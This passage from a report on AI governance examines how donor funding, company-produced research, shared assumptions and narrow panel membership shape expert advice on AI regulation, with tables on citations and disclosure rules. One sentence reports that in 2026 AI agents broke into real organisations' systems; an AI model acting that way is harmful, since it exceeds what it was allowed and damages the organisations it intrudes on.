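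- replies to the same government consultation from centres with and without company money;
- grant agreements or drafts showing that a donor could approve or change the text;
- advice that cost a donor money, which would count against the charge.

Researchers have sometimes pushed for regulation that affects their centres' funders. CSET's researchers promoted the controls that stopped Nvidia selling its best chips in China, although Nvidia's gifts to the centre were so small that losing them would hardly have mattered. Bengio campaigned for binding rules in Canada after Mila had accepted millions from Google. Neither case shows that less famous researchers feel equally free to go against a funder's interests.

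It is harder to tell whether CSET's main donor influenced the centre's advice on chip controls. Matsakis reported in 2023 that some groups in the wider network around effective altruism wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, so CSET's advice suited part of that network. But its researchers were specialists in national security and might have given the same advice with another employer. Shared opinions are not enough to settle the question without further evidence, such as documents showing that the donor had asked for the proposal.

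### Why companies' papers attract more citations

Companies also influence the evidence by producing it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided the credit for each paper according to where its authors worked.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
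|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |

Google DeepMind accounts for 58% of the companies' citations. The other four companies together have about 50,000, fewer than the universities. But the data seem to omit a well-known OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, so the companies' lead is probably larger than the data show.

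These figures do not show that companies have more influence on regulation. They cover all research on generative AI, most of which has nothing to do with safety, and a citation shows that another researcher found a paper useful, not that an official read it. Strauss and colleagues also left out Oxford, Cambridge and Montreal, where several of the centres that advise governments are based.

The subjects of the papers matter more for policy. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, where a product could harm people after its release. The universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published eight. Companies hold the records of how people use their products but have little reason to publish embarrassing findings, and most academics cannot get those records. Legislators who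 rely on published research will therefore learn more about tests before release than about what happens afterwards. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving independent researchers access to data from products in use, which would help more than paying universities to write more papers.

### A small community with shared assumptions

Ahmed and colleagues described how members of the AI safety community often meet through the same forums, prizes and career advice. Many centres also rely on the same few donors. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" but have gaps in their approach to social and political effects. The European campaigning organisation takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

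Some insiders share part of this concern. In CSET's *2023 Annual Report*, Murdick warned of "groupthink" in policy discussions about computing power and AI governance. The spread of the 10²⁶ threshold partly supports that warning, since legislators repeated a number that nobody had publicly justified.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that a philosophy focused on existential risk first spread through company research and eventually reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's and Stanford's. That order is doubtful because Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, a decade before OpenAI existed. Some of these ideas probably travelled from universities to companies.

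The distinction between extreme risks and present harms has also become less clear. In 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, which made loss of control a practical problem for security staff as well as a prediction. But that does not answer the complaint about neglected subjects, because a centre that studies only dangerous agents will have little to tell a labour ministry or a court that uses software to assess defendants.

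Location affects what researchers notice. Casper and colleagues note that Western work on fairness often concentrates on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and the country's 22 official languages also matter. A discrimination test designed in a Californian laboratory could therefore miss the most relevant kind of discrimination in Delhi. Julius reported that Chinasa Okolo said at the launch of the Cape Town hub that "Western-centric approaches" had dominated AI safety and often excluded the experience of people in poorer countries.

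### Who sits on the panels

The expert groups that wrote the most detailed texts drew their members from a small part of the world. None of the EU code's 13 drafters was mainly affiliated with an institution in Africa, Asia or Latin America. In California, most of the expert group worked at Stanford or Berkeley. Local experts are a reasonable choice for a local law, but other governments may copy the result.

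The UN's scientific panel is much broader. Its 40 members include at least four from Africa (Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda), according to IISD. At least two come from Latin America and the Caribbean, and at least eight from Asia, including the Middle East. One of the Asian members is an Indian professor, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. Europe still has at least ten members, a quarter of the panel, though it has less than a tenth of the world's population. The secretary-general nominated 19 women and 21 men, according to Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

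The UN reported that the General Assembly approved the selection by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel also covers a wider range of harms than the early safety summits or the latest International AI Safety Report, which leaves out bias and privacy.

Nationality is an imperfect guide to panel members' experience. The member from Finland, Anna Korhonen, directs a centre at Cambridge, according to UNRIC's *Anna Korhonen appointed for UN panel on Artificial Intelligence*. Some members from poorer countries may also work in richer ones. The panel includes experts from the network of AI for Development, the programme behind the Cape Town hub, according to AI4D (2026). Donors in rich countries therefore helped to support some of the experts who broaden the panel's membership. This does not make those experts less independent, but it means the criticisms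 about funding and exclusion partly overlap.

A seat on a panel does not provide the means to do research either. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African foreign policy institute SAIIA, puts Africa's share of the world's data centre capacity at about 1%. An African panel member can report harms that others overlook, but will usually have to rely on foreign companies or governments for evidence about frontier models.

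### Which rules would answer the charges

| Charge | Rule that would help | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors shape a centre's advice | Publish every donor, the amount and any conditions | CSET partly: it names most donors and gives ranges, but no conditions |
| Experts hide ties to companies | Publish each expert's interests, and exclude company employees | The EU's scientific panel does both |
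| Outsiders pay government advisers | Name the funder beside the adviser's post | The 1970 American law permits outside funding; Politico's report had to reveal the pattern |
| A few countries or institutions dominate | Limit the number of members from each | The UN allows two per nationality or affiliation; the EU panel allows three per nationality |
| Members share the same assumptions | Require different disciplines and views, and publish dissent | The UN asks for an interdisciplinary panel, but has no quota for views on risk |

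The UN General Assembly also requires the panel to have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. An earlier UN draft, from July 2025, encouraged states, companies and foundations to support the panel through contributions that would be made public. Disclosure would let readers compare the panel's donors with its findings.

Tech Policy Press warned that the UN's nationality limit for panel members might exclude outstanding experts. The limit matters most for the United States and China, where much of the leading research takes place. But a panel can still consult experts who are not members.

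Disclosure works only if people report their interests fully. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records of company funding and found that the records revealed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. An earlier paper, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), suggests that journals audit past articles and that journalists routinely ask scientists about company money. Abdalla and Abdalla prefer to cut most financial ties between companies and the academics who study them. Cutting ties would protect independence better than disclosure, but it could leave researchers with less to tell legislators unless governments also gave them a right to test models and examine company data.
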